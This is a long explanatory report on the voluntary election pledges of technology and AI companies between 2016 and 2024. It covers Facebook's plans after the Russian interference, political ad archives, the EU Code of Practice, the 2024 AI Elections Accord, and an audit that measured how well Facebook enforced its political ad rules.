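# Technology companies' voluntary election pledges, 2016 to 2024, and how well they were kept

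## What technology companies promised before elections, 2016 to 2024

Between 2016 and 2024, the companies that run the large social networks, and later those that build artificial intelligence, made public promises about their conduct around national elections. No law required them to make these pledges or to keep them. The pledges covered political advertising, fake accounts, false news stories and, towards the end of the period, AI-made pictures and voices. Some were blog posts by a single firm, and others were codes of practice that a government had asked for. In February 2024, twenty companies jointly announced an accord on AI-made deception at a security conference in Munich.

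A platform is an online service that carries what its users and advertisers publish, such as Facebook, YouTube or Twitter (X since 2023). Generative AI is software that produces new text, pictures, sound or video on request, using patterns learned from a very large number of examples. Disinformation is false or misleading information that someone spreads to deceive or for gain. The European Union's Code of Practice on Disinformation, one of the main pledges, uses a somewhat narrower definition. The material must be verifiably false or misleading and potentially harmful to the public, and the code excludes satire, honest reporting errors, misleading commercial advertising and openly partisan news (ten Thije, 2019, *Online platforms and the advertising industry deliver EU Code of Practice*).

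### The 2016 election

Before and after Donald Trump beat Hillary Clinton in the US presidential election of November 2016, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation based in St Petersburg, ran accounts on American social networks whose operators posed as Americans. Facebook disclosed part of this activity on 6 September 2017 (Abramson, 2017), when its chief security officer reported that about 470 fake accounts and pages, probably run from Russia, had bought roughly 3,000 ads for about $100,000 between June 2015 and May 2017 (Stamos, 2017). Most of the ads did not name the election or a candidate, but focused on race, immigration, gun rights and other subjects that already divided Americans.

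Paid ads were a small part of the Internet Research Agency's operation, though they drew most of the early attention. The fullest official account is the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*, whose volume on social media came out in October 2019. The committee counted nearly 3,400 paid ads on Facebook and Instagram, compared with more than 61,500 Facebook posts, 116,000 Instagram posts and 10.4 million tweets that the agency's staff wrote and published for free. The agency spent about $1.25 million a month, and its two years of Facebook advertising cost less than a tenth of that. Its activity rose after election day, by 238 percent on Instagram and 59 percent on Facebook.

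The committee acknowledged that it could see little of the activity itself and relied largely on the companies to find the Russian accounts and hand over the data. It concluded that nobody, including the companies, knew the full extent of the activity, so these figures are best read as a minimum.

### Promises while Congress debated

Facebook had begun making promises before it found the Russian ads. In December 2016 the worry was hoaxes, many of them posted by spammers who earned money from the traffic. *Addressing Hoaxes and Fake News* (Mosseri, 2016) announced that the company would send suspect stories to outside fact-checkers. If they judged a story false, Facebook would mark it as disputed, link to an explanation and bar anyone from promoting it as an ad. It might also show the story lower in the news feed, but users could still share it. *Facebook announces plan to fight fake news*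 (Full Fact, 2016), a British fact-checking charity's response, dates the announcement to 15 December. The first American partners, according to the Columbia Journalism Review, were ABC News, the Associated Press, FactCheck.org, PolitiFact and Snopes.

The broader plan came on 21 September 2017, two weeks after the disclosure about Russian ads, when Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, set out nine steps in a live video. Pullen (2017) summarised them that day in *Mark Zuckerberg Outlines Facebook’s Plan to Fight Russian Election Hacking*, and Larry's World's *What Mark Zuckerberg said about Facebook and Russian election ads* reproduces the text. In Zuckerberg's order, Facebook would:

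1. work with the US government's investigations and give Congress the Russian ads;
2. continue its own inquiry into 2016, including how the campaigns had used its tools;
3. show which page had paid for a political ad, and let anyone see all the ads a page was running;
4. strengthen its review of political ads;
5. more than double its election integrity team within a year, and add over 250 people across its security and safety teams;
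6. set up a channel to warn election commissions of risks to their own elections;
7. share more information about threats with other technology and security companies;
8. build services to support democratic debate, such as protection against political harassment and better ballot information;
9. protect the German election due that weekend.

The first, second and last steps of Facebook's plan mostly described work already under way. Zuckerberg called the third, on political ads, perhaps the most important, which is a little odd given the Senate's later finding that paid ads had been marginal to the Russian effort. But the press and Congress were asking about ads at the time, and American law already required political advertisers to say who had paid for ads on television, but not online. Zuckerberg also conceded that Facebook could not realistically stop all interference by governments,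 only make it much harder.

That week, Democrats in Congress had urged the Federal Election Commission, the US campaign finance regulator, to force the disclosure of online ad buyers, according to Business Insider's *The 9 steps that Mark Zuckerberg says Facebook will take*. On 10 October the regulator announced that it would reopen its online disclosure rules for public comment, according to EPIC's *Senate Bill to Improve Transparency and Accountability for Online Political Ads* (2017). Nine days later three senators introduced the Honest Ads Act. The bill would require any platform with at least 50 million monthly viewers to keep a public file of the election ads of every buyer who spent more than $500 there, according to Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Klobuchar, McCain Introduce Legislation to Improve National Security* (2017). The file would include a copy of each ad, its target audience,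 number of views and price, and the buyer's contact details.

The companies then built much of this without waiting for the law. The following week Twitter thanked the bill's sponsors by name and promised a public centre where anyone could look up its advertisers. The ad archives opened one after another the next year, ahead of the midterm elections of November 2018:

- Facebook's opened on 24 May. It covered ads on political issues as well as those about candidates and, as Leathern (2018) wrote in *Shining a Light on Ads With Political Content*, would keep them searchable for up to seven years.
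- Twitter's opened on 28 June, according to Silicon Republic's *Twitter makes ad transparency tools available to all users* (2018).
- Google's opened on 15 August. Smith (2018), in *Introducing a new transparency report for political ads*, limited it to federal candidates at first and said the company was looking at ways to add issue ads.

Google's reporting threshold was $500, the same figure as in the bill.

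Congress was slower to act. Supporters had to reintroduce the Honest Ads Act in 2019 (Senator Mark Warner, *The Honest Ads Act*, 2019), and that October the Senate Intelligence Committee was still recommending that Congress consider such a law.

### Three forms of pledge

Each pledge described so far came from one company acting alone. The company writes the text, decides what it means and can change it without asking anyone, so it can act quickly. Twitter, for example, announced a ban on political advertising in the autumn of 2019 and published the detailed rules in mid-November, as MPR News' *Twitter details political ads ban, issue ads allowed* (2019) reported.

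When companies agree a code with a government, the government can ask about their progress, but governments' role in drafting these codes has varied widely. The European Commission, the EU's executive, initiated the EU Code, but platforms and the advertising industry wrote it, as Honoré (2020) notes in *ERGA report on disinformation*. When signatories produced a stronger version in 2022, each chose which commitments to take on. The Commission said it did not endorse the text, though it thought the code as a whole met its expectations. In Canada, the government released a declaration after talks with the platforms and invited companies to support it. Microsoft and Facebook were the first to do so, according to the Government of Canada's *Minister Gould releases declaration on online integrity ahead of 2019 federal election* (2019).

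The Election Commission of India's *Leap of Faith* recounts that on 19 March 2019 the commission urged platforms and their trade association to regulate themselves, pointing to India's Model Code of Conduct, which it said had worked well without a statute behind it. The association presented a code the next day. In its *Voluntary Code of Ethics by Social Media Platforms* (2019), the commission credited its own "vigorous persuasion". In the Netherlands, political parties signed a code alongside the platforms, and the intergovernmental body International IDEA helped draft it, according to Stapel's *New Code of Conduct on transparency of online political advertising* (2021). In Australia, the industry association DIGI produced a code after the federal government asked for one. AI developers also made commitments to the Biden administration in July 2023, but these concerned AI safety in general,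 and elections were at most a side matter.

In an accord among companies, competing firms publicly make the same promises, and no government is a party. Facebook, Google, Twitter and others issued a joint statement of this kind in August 2020, before that year's US presidential election, after meeting with federal agencies about threats to the vote. The AI Elections Accord of February 2024 is the largest example. It covers AI-made audio, video and images that fake the words or actions of candidates and election officials, or that give voters false information about how to vote. The companies announced it at the Munich Security Conference, which published the eight commitments (Munich Security Conference, 2024). Twenty companies signed on the first day, as O'Brien and Swenson (2024) reported in *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI*; the Munich Security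 Conference's *Signatories of the AI Elections Accord* lists 27. They include platforms, AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, security firms and the chip designer Arm.

In order of date, the main pledges were these.

| Date | Who pledged | To whom | Form | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 December 2016 | Facebook | The public | One company | Outside fact-checking of hoaxes |
| 21 September 2017 | Facebook | The public | One company | Nine steps on election integrity |
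| May to August 2018 | Facebook, Twitter, Google, separately | The public | One company | Ad archives |
| October 2018 (text published 26 September) | Facebook, Google, Twitter, Mozilla, advertising bodies | European Commission | Code with government | Disinformation, political ads, fake accounts |
| 20 March 2019 | Facebook, WhatsApp, Twitter, Google, ShareChat, TikTok and their trade association | Election Commission of India | Code with government | Political ads and unlawful posts |
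| 27 May 2019, updated August 2021 | Microsoft and Facebook, later Google, Twitter, TikTok and others | Government of Canada | Code with government | Integrity of federal elections |
| November 2019 | Twitter | The public | One company | Ban on political ads |
| August 2020 | Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Twitter and others | The US public | Accord among companies | Joint work against election threats |
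| 9 February 2021 | Facebook, Google, Snapchat, TikTok and 11 parties | Dutch voters and government | Code with government | Openness of online political ads |
| February 2021 | Members of DIGI | Australian public and government | Code with government | Disinformation and misinformation |
| 16 June 2022 | 34 signatories | European Commission | Code with government | Stronger EU Code |
| July 2023 | Seven AI developers | White House | Code with government | Safety of AI in general |
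| 16 February 2024 | 20 companies, later 27 | The public | Accord among companies | AI-made election deception |

Some of the dates are approximate because some companies signed up later. Microsoft joined the EU Code in May 2019 and TikTok in June 2020, according to the European Commission's *2018 Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2022).

### Why a company might sign

Companies rarely explain their motives except in press releases, so the reasons have to come partly from timing and from what others were threatening.

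Reputation is the easiest motive to see. Facebook bought ads to publicize its promises in 2017. *Facebook ads run on Politico on Nov. 4, 2017*, a page on a site about the 2016 campaign, also reproduces the text of a full-page ad from the *New York Times* that October. In 2024 the AI firms had a new product to protect. Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, gave this commercial reason fairly openly when he said in Munich that digital abuse must not threaten AI's "generational opportunity" for economies, health and science.

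Companies made almost all of these pledges under the threat of regulation. Reuters' *Google provides data on U.S. political advertising* (2018) reported the ad archives alongside the prospect of American disclosure rules, and Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Google adds political data to transparency reports* (2018) said the firms hoped to avoid legislation by acting first. That is a trade journalist's interpretation, and no company admitted it, but the timing fits. The month before Canada's declaration, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau said that Ottawa might have to regulate the platforms, according to iPhone in Canada's *Facebook, Microsoft Sign Ottawa’s Declaration on Electoral Integrity*, which cited Reuters. The European Commission also kept the option of regulating if it found the signatories' efforts inadequate.

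Heading off a law cannot be the only reason companies signed, though, because some signed when a law was plainly on its way. The Dutch House of Representatives had voted unanimously in October 2020 to ask for rules on online ads, and the Dutch code's text, in International IDEA's *Dutch Code of Conduct Transparency Online Political Advertisements*, presents it as anticipating Dutch and European legislation. The 2022 EU Code was openly a step towards the Digital Services Act, the EU law on the duties of large platforms. The European Commission's *Disinformation* (2022) said the code aimed at recognition under that law, and warned of fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover for very large platforms that repeatedly broke the code and failed to reduce risks. A company that expects a law may sign to gain some say in the rules or to get its systems ready.

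Some attackers target several companies at once. The Internet Research Agency had worked on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube together, and Zuckerberg's seventh step called for sharing information because anyone abusing Facebook was almost certainly trying to abuse other platforms too. No company can deal with such attackers alone, which partly explains why rivals sign accords. In 2024 Meta's Nick Clegg made a similar case for the AI accord, saying that no single company, government or civil society organisation could deal with the technology alone. An accord covers only the companies that sign it, and Midjourney, a popular AI image generator, was not among the first signatories.

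Companies also make pledges more readily when doing so requires little of them. Twitter's political advertising brought in less than $3 million in the 2018 midterm campaign, according to MPR News, so the company gave up little by banning it. O'Brien and Swenson thought that vague commitments and the lack of binding requirements had probably helped to bring such a varied group of companies into the Munich accord.

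## How the pledges were worded and what could be checked

Loose wording makes a pledge easier to sign, and it also makes it harder for anyone outside to find out later whether the company kept it. How far outsiders can check a promise depends on how well its text answers five questions:

1. Who acts?
2. What will they do?
3. By when?
4. By what number: how much, how many or how often?
5. Who outside the company can see whether it happened?

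A pledge can be specific and still be hard to check. When Facebook promised in September 2017 to more than double its election integrity team within a year, it named an action, a deadline and a number. But only Facebook knew how large the team was and whom it counted as a member, so outsiders could not verify the result. The ad archives of 2018 were easier to check, because anyone could open one and search it.

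Checking a pledge can also mean asking whether the company reported on its work, whether it did what it had promised, or whether that changed anything. Facebook told the European Commission that in March and April 2019 it had acted against more than 600,000 ads a month in the EU for being low-quality, misleading or designed to get around its systems. The Commission's *Assessment of the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2020) lists the figure among the EU Code's achievements. But Commission staff also found that some of the platforms' ad policies dealt with matters such as unsupported commercial claims, which had little to do with disinformation. So Facebook had reported on its work, but nobody could tell from the figure how many of the ads contained disinformation, how far the company had kept its commitment, or whether Europeans saw less disinformation that spring.

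Checking whether a company's report meets a pledge's requirements takes less work than checking whether the report is true, and measuring the pledge's effect takes the most. In *But did they really?*, Mündges and Park (2024) compared the platforms' reports with what the EU Code required, which they could do by reading. They wrote that checking whether the reports were true would require subject expertise, staff and access to the companies' data. Measuring effect would also require an estimate of what would have happened without the pledge.

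### The text of the AI Elections Accord

The AI Elections Accord's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) limits its pledge to deceptive content, which it defines as convincing AI-made audio, video or images that fake candidates, election officials or "other key stakeholders" in an election, or that give false information about when, where or how to vote.

The accord's definition does not cover written text. If a chatbot tells a voter in writing that the polls open a day later than they do, the accord does not apply, although it would cover the same false date in a cloned voice. The Brennan Center (2024), a law and policy institute at New York University, criticised the omission because people had already used chatbots to spread election misinformation. The definition also seems to exclude an AI-made photograph of ballots in a rubbish skip with no official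 present, because it neither impersonates anyone nor misstates the voting rules. The signatories acknowledged that older editing tricks, or "cheapfakes", could serve the same purposes, but left them out too.

The accord also covers only large platforms open to the public and open foundational models, which are general-purpose models that others can download and build on. It excludes research models and demonstrations, and models intended primarily for sale to other businesses. No outside body decides which models are covered, and a picture made with a business tool can reach voters as easily as any other.

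Within those limits the signatories committed to eight steps:

1. Develop and implement technology against deceptive content. This includes supporting tools that identify AI-made images, continuing to invest in provenance signals (information in a file that shows where it came from), and "working toward attaching" such information to realistic AI output "as appropriate".
2. Assess the models that the accord covers for their election risks.
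3. On platforms, "seeking to detect" deceptive content meant for the public.
4. On platforms, "seeking to appropriately address" what they detect, consistently with free expression and safety.
5. Share best practices, and explore ways to share tools and technical signals.
6. Be open with the public about all this, for instance by publishing policies.
7. Continue to engage with civil society groups, academics and other experts.
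8. Support public awareness, for instance through education campaigns.

Most of these pledges are promises of effort, so a platform that seeks to detect fake videos keeps its word even if it finds none. The companies promised to continue investing in provenance technology and talking to outside experts, and a company already doing so could keep those promises by not stopping. The promise to assess models is firmer, since a company either does it or doesn't, but no company promised to publish the results. As O'Brien and Swenson reported at the launch, the companies did not commit to ban or remove deepfakes.

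The text lists seven broader goals before the eight steps, and these are also qualified. The companies would take "reasonable precautions" against people generating deceptive content, and would attach provenance signals "where appropriate and technically feasible". But the goals go further than the steps in two respects. One goal is to respond swiftly to incidents, while no step mentions speed. Another is to evaluate together the results of the companies' handling of deceptive content. This is the only goal about results, and no step is devoted to it.

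The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) rates the signatories' progress and applies stricter scrutiny to commitments with binding wording. Its appendix on method treats "this might include" and "for instance" as non-binding and "by sharing best practices" as binding. The steps on detecting fakes, responding to them and informing the public all use non-binding phrasing, though voters would be most likely to notice these steps.

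The companies made all these promises "through 2024", which set an end date for the promises but no deadline for completing any of the work. Several countries with elections that year, including Taiwan and Indonesia, had already voted when the companies signed in February. The text also set no reporting schedule. Many signatories did publish accounts of their work, in the AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update* (2024) or in letters to a senator, but each chose what to include. The Brennan Center wrote in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) that these accounts varied widely and often gave outsiders too little information to judge the companies' work, and attributed this to the lack of agreed metrics.

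### The two versions of the EU Code

The *EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* of 2018 has 15 commitments in five groups: the placement of ads, political and issue advertising, fake accounts and bots, help for users, and help for researchers. The European Commission has also given the total as 21, which equals the 15 plus the six numbered items on measurement and reporting that follow. Signatories chose the commitments that fitted their products, technical capabilities and legal liability. They could drop any commitment, or leave the code, at any time by giving notice. If a signatory would not keep its commitments, the most the others could do was invite it to withdraw.

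Much of the wording is as loose as the accord's. On political ads, the platforms promised to enable public disclosure, which "could include" who had paid and how much. On issue ads, which promote a position on a subject such as health or the environment, they promised reasonable efforts towards "devising approaches" to disclosure, starting with a working definition. By 2020 only Facebook had produced one, according to the European Commission. The last of the fifteen commitments, to hold an annual event for academics, fact-checkers and others, is probably the easiest to check but one of the least important. The reporting commitments are titled "Key Performance Indicators" but set no numerical targets. Signatories would publish a yearly report, which "may include" various details, and choose an objective third party to review it.

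The Commission convened the Sounding Board of the Multistakeholder Forum on Disinformation Online, a panel of media, civil society, fact-checking and academic representatives, to advise on the draft code. Before anyone had signed, the panel found in *The Sounding Board's Unanimous Final Opinion on the So-Called Code of Practice* (2018) that the draft had "no measurable objectives", and therefore no way to monitor progress. The panel refused to call it a code of practice. Two years later, Europe's media regulators judged the measures "too general in terms of content and structure", in a passage that Statewatch's *Assessment of the implementation of the Code of Practice on Disinformation* reproduces.

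The European Commission (2021) then asked that a new version of the code include service-level indicators, to measure the results of each company's own policies, and structural indicators, to measure the code's overall effect on disinformation in the EU. The signatories adopted both in *The Strengthened Code of Practice on Disinformation 2022* (2022) and widened the definition of disinformation to include falsehoods that people share without meaning harm.

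The 2022 version has 44 commitments and 128 measures, according to the European Commission's *The 2022 Code of Practice on Disinformation*. (The 2025 *Code of Conduct on Disinformation*, a nearly identical text now recognised under the Digital Services Act, has 43 commitments.) Each commitment sets an objective, and its measures are the specific steps towards it. Most measures have reporting elements, which are questions that signatories must answer in writing or numbers that they must supply. Signatories still choose their commitments, but they must explain why if they leave one out as irrelevant to their services.

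The 2022 version also gave signatories six months to put their measures into practice and seven to deliver a first report. After that the largest platforms would report every six months and the others every year, with figures for each EU country. The reports go on a public website, the Transparency Centre, where signatories must also post policy changes within 30 days. The first reports from five companies came to 859 pages.

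Besides those reports, the largest platforms agreed to pay for independent audits of how they implemented the code, which EU DisinfoLab (2022), a research group, described as the code's only enforcement mechanism. To measure the code's effect, the signatories promised to publish the first structural indicators within nine months. They missed that deadline, and Mündges and Park called the promise unfulfilled. The company TrustLab had run a pilot in three countries, searching platforms for keywords linked to disinformation and calculating the share of results that were false or misleading. Mündges and Park objected that people mostly come across posts in personalised feeds, which a keyword search does not measure.

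The added detail still left some of the wording loose. For several measures, signatories must provide "meaningful metrics" or report "to the extent possible", and the campaign group Avaaz complained in *EU Disinformation Code* that several indicators did not specify which data the platforms had to supply. The indicators also generally have no targets, so a company must report a number, but any number meets the requirement. Some commitments concern work inside the code's permanent task-force, which is chaired by the Commission and made up of signatories, regulators and other public bodies. Mündges and Park noted that outsiders could not judge that work without the minutes or interviews with participants.

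### One promise from each text

In the accord, the companies promised to work toward attaching machine-readable information, as appropriate, to realistic audio, video and images that users make with the models it covers. By contrast, in Measure 27.3 of the 2022 EU Code, platforms promised to cooperate with an independent body that would vet researchers and their projects, so that researchers who need personal data to study disinformation could get it.

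| Question | Accord: marking AI-made media | EU Code 2022, Measure 27.3: data for researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | Signatories with models that the accord covers | Platforms that signed up to the measure |
| What act? | "Working toward" marking files, "as appropriate" | Cooperating with the body so that vetted researchers get personal data |
| By when? | During 2024, with no date for finishing | Once the body exists, with no fixed date for that |
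| By what number? | None | How many vetted projects the company has worked with or given data to, with no target |
| Who outside can see? | Nobody has a right to information, though anyone can test a file for a readable mark | The public, through regular reports, and the body itself |

A company could have kept the accord's promise by spending 2024 designing a marking system, without marking any files. Measure 27.3 is much better worded, but it depends on a body that did not exist when the companies signed. They had promised to help develop that body "within a reasonable timeline", and until it was running, a platform could report no projects without breaking the measure. The signatories partly allowed for this in Measure 27.4, which committed them to run pilot programmes in the meantime and state how many research teams took part.

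The required number also has a weakness. It includes projects with which a platform has "initiated cooperation" as well as those to which it has given data, so a platform that had opened talks with twenty research teams and sent data to none could arguably report twenty. EU DisinfoLab welcomed the independent body but thought the wording of this indicator left important questions open. Still, the researchers would know whether the data had arrived, and the body could compare the company's figure with its own list of approved projects.

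The accord's promise can be partly tested without a company's cooperation. Anyone can make a picture with the company's public tool and check whether the file carries a readable mark. This test can't show whether the company broke its promise, because the words "as appropriate" allow for unmarked files.

### The case for loose wording, and the case against

Defenders of loose wording argue that the technology changes quickly, so a company that promises to use a particular watermark may find a year later that people can strip it out. The accord's signatories accepted that all such solutions have limitations. Defenders also argue that companies need different commitments because their products differ. Arm designs chips and has no posts to label, and a search engine cannot do what a video app does. Nick Clegg of Meta, who said that each company "quite rightly" had its own content policies, told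 O'Brien and Swenson that the accord was not an attempt "to impose a straitjacket on everybody".

The third argument, free expression, is probably the best. Most disinformation is lawful, and a company that promised to remove a fixed number of false posts would have a reason to remove true posts and jokes too. The 2018 EU Code's signatories wrote that they should not adopt policies of deleting lawful posts "solely on the basis that they are thought to be 'false'". The accord's signatories promised to protect satire and political, artistic and educational expression.

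But vague promises can threaten free expression too. The free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 objected in *EU: New Code of Practice on Disinformation* that officials were monitoring the platforms on an undefined basis. Companies that wanted to avoid a harsher law would then try to guess what the authorities wanted, and nothing in that process protected users' rights. On this view, a precise text protects speakers better because everyone can see what a government has and has not asked for.

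The 2022 EU Code also weakens the other two arguments. Because its signatories differed, they chose which commitments to make and explained the gaps, and smaller firms got simpler reporting. They gave the task-force the job of updating the text as technology changed. All three arguments are about which acts a company should promise, and they give little reason to leave out a date for a public report or a list of figures to put in it. In 2024 the Brennan Center asked the accord's signatories for monthly reports on, among other things, how many staff worked full time on identifying AI-made material, how much of it they had removed, and how many moderators spoke the languages of the countries that were voting. A company could publish all of that without committing to any particular technology or removing more posts.

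The remaining argument is a practical one, that companies will not sign a demanding text, and there is a little evidence for it. Twitter, under its new owner Elon Musk, left the EU Code in May 2023 after filing a first report, to which Mündges and Park gave their lowest possible score. Nine months later, as X, it signed the accord, which required no report. One company under a new owner does not prove much.

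## Political advertising

Outsiders have checked the companies' promises on political advertising more thoroughly than their other promises, because the ad archives are public. However, the archives contain only ads that the buyer or the platform has marked as political. Their value therefore depends on how many buyers declare their political ads and how well the platforms find the undeclared ones.

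### How an ad reaches the archive

Researchers have studied Facebook's system more closely than any other. Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues (2022), in *An Audit of Facebook’s Political Ad Policy Enforcement*, describe how it worked in 2020 and early 2021:

1. The buyer proves their identity and location to Facebook.
2. The buyer writes a disclaimer naming whoever is paying.
3. When placing an ad, the buyer marks it as political and attaches the disclaimer.
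4. Facebook reviews the ads that buyers have not marked, mostly with software and sometimes with staff. If it finds a political one at this point, the ad never runs and leaves no public record.
5. If an undeclared ad passes the review and starts running, Facebook's software or a user's report may still flag it. Facebook then stops the ad and archives it with a note that it ran without a disclaimer. The public never learns who paid.
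6. The archive keeps political ads for seven years, with rough ranges for their cost and number of views. Other ads disappear from public view when they stop running.

Facebook's definition of a political ad covers ads by or about candidates and parties, ads about any election, and ads on social issues that "seek to influence public opinion". Its rules on declaring these ads were compulsory in about 120 countries, though in half of those they left out social issues. Declaring an ad was voluntary everywhere else.

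Most of this depends on the buyer's honesty. A buyer who skips the third step also avoids the first two, and then only Facebook's own review can catch the ad.

In May 2025, Meta, Facebook's parent company, decided to remove expired political ads from the archive, according to Pitt Cyber's *Social Media Election Policy Tracker*, a dated list of platform policies. The oldest ads in the archive turned seven that month. In June 2026, ahead of the US midterm elections, Meta (2026) announced a new tool, "About this ad", to present its information about each ad.

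### What the archives held in 2019

The European Parliament elections of May 2019 were the first big test of the archives in Europe. Facebook, Google and Twitter had promised under the EU Code to make political ads public, and the national media regulators, working together as ERGA, monitored the results for the European Commission. The regulators credited all three companies with setting up labels and archives. They also found political ads without the right label. They could not work out how many there were because the companies did not give them access to all ads, which in effect limited their checks to ads already identified as political.

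Only Facebook had defined issue ads in Europe, so the other two companies' archives would have left out most ads like the Internet Research Agency's.

Even the ads that Facebook had identified were sometimes hard to access. Le Pochat and colleagues list several works that documented missing or inconsistent data in the programming interface researchers use to search Facebook's archive. These include ERGA's report, an assessment by the office of the French ambassador for digital affairs, and a log that the browser maker Mozilla kept of its data collection in the EU. A later outage made 40 percent of the ads in the archive inaccessible. Facebook did not announce it, and researchers discovered it themselves.

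Researchers needed another source of ads to see what the archives lacked. For Brazil's 2018 election, Silva and colleagues asked volunteers to install a browser extension that collected the ads Facebook showed them (*Facebook Ads Monitor*, 2020). Of 38,110 ads that Facebook had not marked as political, the researchers' software classified 835, about 2 percent, as political. When they checked the 835 by hand, they judged 19 not political and were unsure about 2.

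Matias and colleagues (2021), in *Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems*, tested whether Facebook and Google wrongly blocked non-political ads. Before the 2018 US midterms, they submitted ads that could be mistaken for political ones, such as ads for Veterans Day events and national parks. Facebook wrongly blocked 10 of 238, or 4.2 percent, and Google blocked none. The researchers could not tell whether Google was more accurate than Facebook, had narrower rules, or was hardly enforcing its rules.

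### An audit of 33.8 million ads

Neither study could measure how much Facebook missed across its whole service. Le Pochat and colleagues measured this, at least for pages (the public profiles from which advertisers place ads) with some record of political advertising. They used the website of Facebook's Ad Library, which shows every ad that a page is currently running, political or not. They listed every page in 71 countries that had recently run at least one ad marked as political. From 9 July 2020 to 9 February 2021, their software copied those pages' ads about once a day, and it checked each ad again after 14 days to see whether Facebook had since marked it as political.

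Researchers collected 4.2 million political ads and 29.6 million others from 215,030 Facebook advertisers, in a period that included the US presidential election and Brazil's municipal elections. Advertisers had declared all but 72,678 (1.7 percent) of the political ads themselves, and Facebook detected the rest after they started running.

Not all of those 72,678 ads were political. Three of the researchers judged a random sample of 300 ads from US advertisers by Facebook's own definition. They agreed that 166 (55 percent) were not political and 65 (22 percent) were, but disagreed on the other 69. Applying the 55 percent to all 72,678 ads gives about 40,191 false alarms. The researchers counted the remaining 32,487 as correct.

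Facebook's policy treats every ad from a politician or party as political, whatever its content. Researchers used this rule to count the ads that Facebook had missed, because it needs no interpretation. They used official registers, curated lists and the pages' own descriptions to identify about 102,600 pages that clearly belonged to political actors. Those pages had run 116,963 ads that neither the buyer nor Facebook had marked as political.

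Two standard measures summarise these counts. Precision is the share of the ads Facebook detected that really were political:

32,487 ÷ (32,487 + 40,191) = 0.45

Recall is the share of undeclared political ads that Facebook detected:

32,487 ÷ (32,487 + 116,963) = 0.22

Across the three groups, Facebook made the wrong decision on 157,154 of 189,641 ads. These totals give the 83 percent error rate in *Summary of findings* by Cybersecurity for Democracy, a New York University group that includes some of the authors.

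A recall of 0.22 means that Facebook missed 78 percent of the undeclared political ads in the count. Yet those missed ads were less than 3 percent of all the political ads in the study. Both figures are correct, because they divide the same 116,963 ads by different totals:

| Total | Number of ads | Share that Facebook missed |
|---|---|---|
| All political ads, declared or not | 4,308,324 | 2.7% |
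| All ads from clearly political pages | 2,593,727 | 4.5% |
| Undeclared political ads that Facebook caught or missed | 149,450 | 78% |
| Undeclared ads from clearly political pages | 122,973 | 95% |

For someone using the archive to study ordinary campaigns, the first row matters most, and it is fairly reassuring, though most of the credit belongs to the advertisers who declared their ads. The last two rows show how Facebook did when a buyer had not followed the rules. Facebook made its 2017 promises because of buyers like the Internet Research Agency, which would have been very unlikely to declare its ads.

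However, the recall figure of 0.22 excludes ads that Facebook stopped at its first review, because outsiders cannot see them. Facebook said that between 1 March and election day in 2020 it rejected about 3.3 million submissions aimed at the US from buyers who had not completed its authorisation process. Some of these were probably resubmissions of the same ads, so they cannot simply be added to the correct decisions. But Facebook may well have stopped many more undeclared ads than the recall figure suggests.

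Other choices in the calculation favoured Facebook. The researchers counted the disputed ads as correct detections. If they had counted only the 22 percent that all three agreed on, precision would have fallen to 0.22 and recall to about 0.12. They also counted correct detections among all advertisers, but missed ads only among obvious political pages, where political ads should be easiest to spot. The study excluded pages whose ads no one had ever marked as political.

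The false-alarm figure is the weakest of the three counts because the researchers applied a rate from 300 American ads to the whole world. The sample size alone gives that rate a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The researchers suspected the rate was higher in other countries, because Facebook missed more ads there, but they did not measure it. They also did not collect about a quarter of the political ads that the archive later listed, partly because the website would not load more than 7,800 ads at a time for a single Facebook page. They regarded their totals as minimums.

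### Which ads Facebook got wrong

Of the 166 ads in the American sample that Facebook wrongly identified as political, 73 advertised ordinary products or services. Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Samples of ads misclassified by Facebook* includes one from a Ford dealer in Las Vegas inviting people to look at its new models. Other misclassified ads gave information about Covid-19 or health, where the rule on influencing public opinion is hard to apply. Laura Edelson, one of the study's lead authors, said in an NPR report carried by WXPR (2021) that the high US rate of false alarms had surprised her. These errors harm advertisers, whose ads Facebook takes down, and fill the archive with ads that aren't political.

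The vague definition of social issues probably explains some of the errors on both sides. Three researchers who had studied the policy closely could not agree on 23 percent of the ads Facebook had detected, so a small charity can hardly know whether it must declare its ad. Le Pochat and colleagues cite a study by Sosnovik and Goga, who had volunteers label ads. Buyers had failed to declare 4 percent of the ads the volunteers considered strongly political and 26 percent of those considered marginally political.

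The 116,963 missed ads came from pages that mostly described themselves as political, so vague wording cannot explain why Facebook missed them. The researchers recommended that Facebook monitor such pages more strictly. If Facebook had treated every ad from these pages as political, as its own policy required, it would have missed none of them.

The share of political ads that Facebook missed varied greatly by country. Among pages that described themselves as political, it missed 0.85 percent of ads in the US, 34 percent in Argentina, 37 percent in North Macedonia and 45 percent in Malaysia. The US rate was low because few undeclared ads ran there in the first place. Facebook's detection of undeclared ads does not appear to have been better in the US. On a slightly broader list of US political pages, it caught 416 of the 11,356 ads that buyers failed to declare, or 3.7 percent, compared with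 4.9 percent worldwide. American campaigns may have known the rules better, or Facebook's first review may have been stricter there. The researchers could not separate the possible causes, which also include language and the attention that a big election attracts.

### What happened after detection

Of the undeclared political ads that Facebook detected, it caught half within two days. But many ads run for only a few days. Another 49,263 ads appear to have finished before Facebook marked them as political, and 5,885 of those it caught within 14 days had already run for more than a week. The ads caught within 14 days had cost buyers between $12.2 million and $20.7 million, and users had seen them more than 2 billion times without being told that they were political.

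Detection seldom led to lasting consequences. The 75 pages with the most detected ads all kept advertising. Twenty-two began to declare more of their ads, but 12 of these soon returned to their earlier practice.

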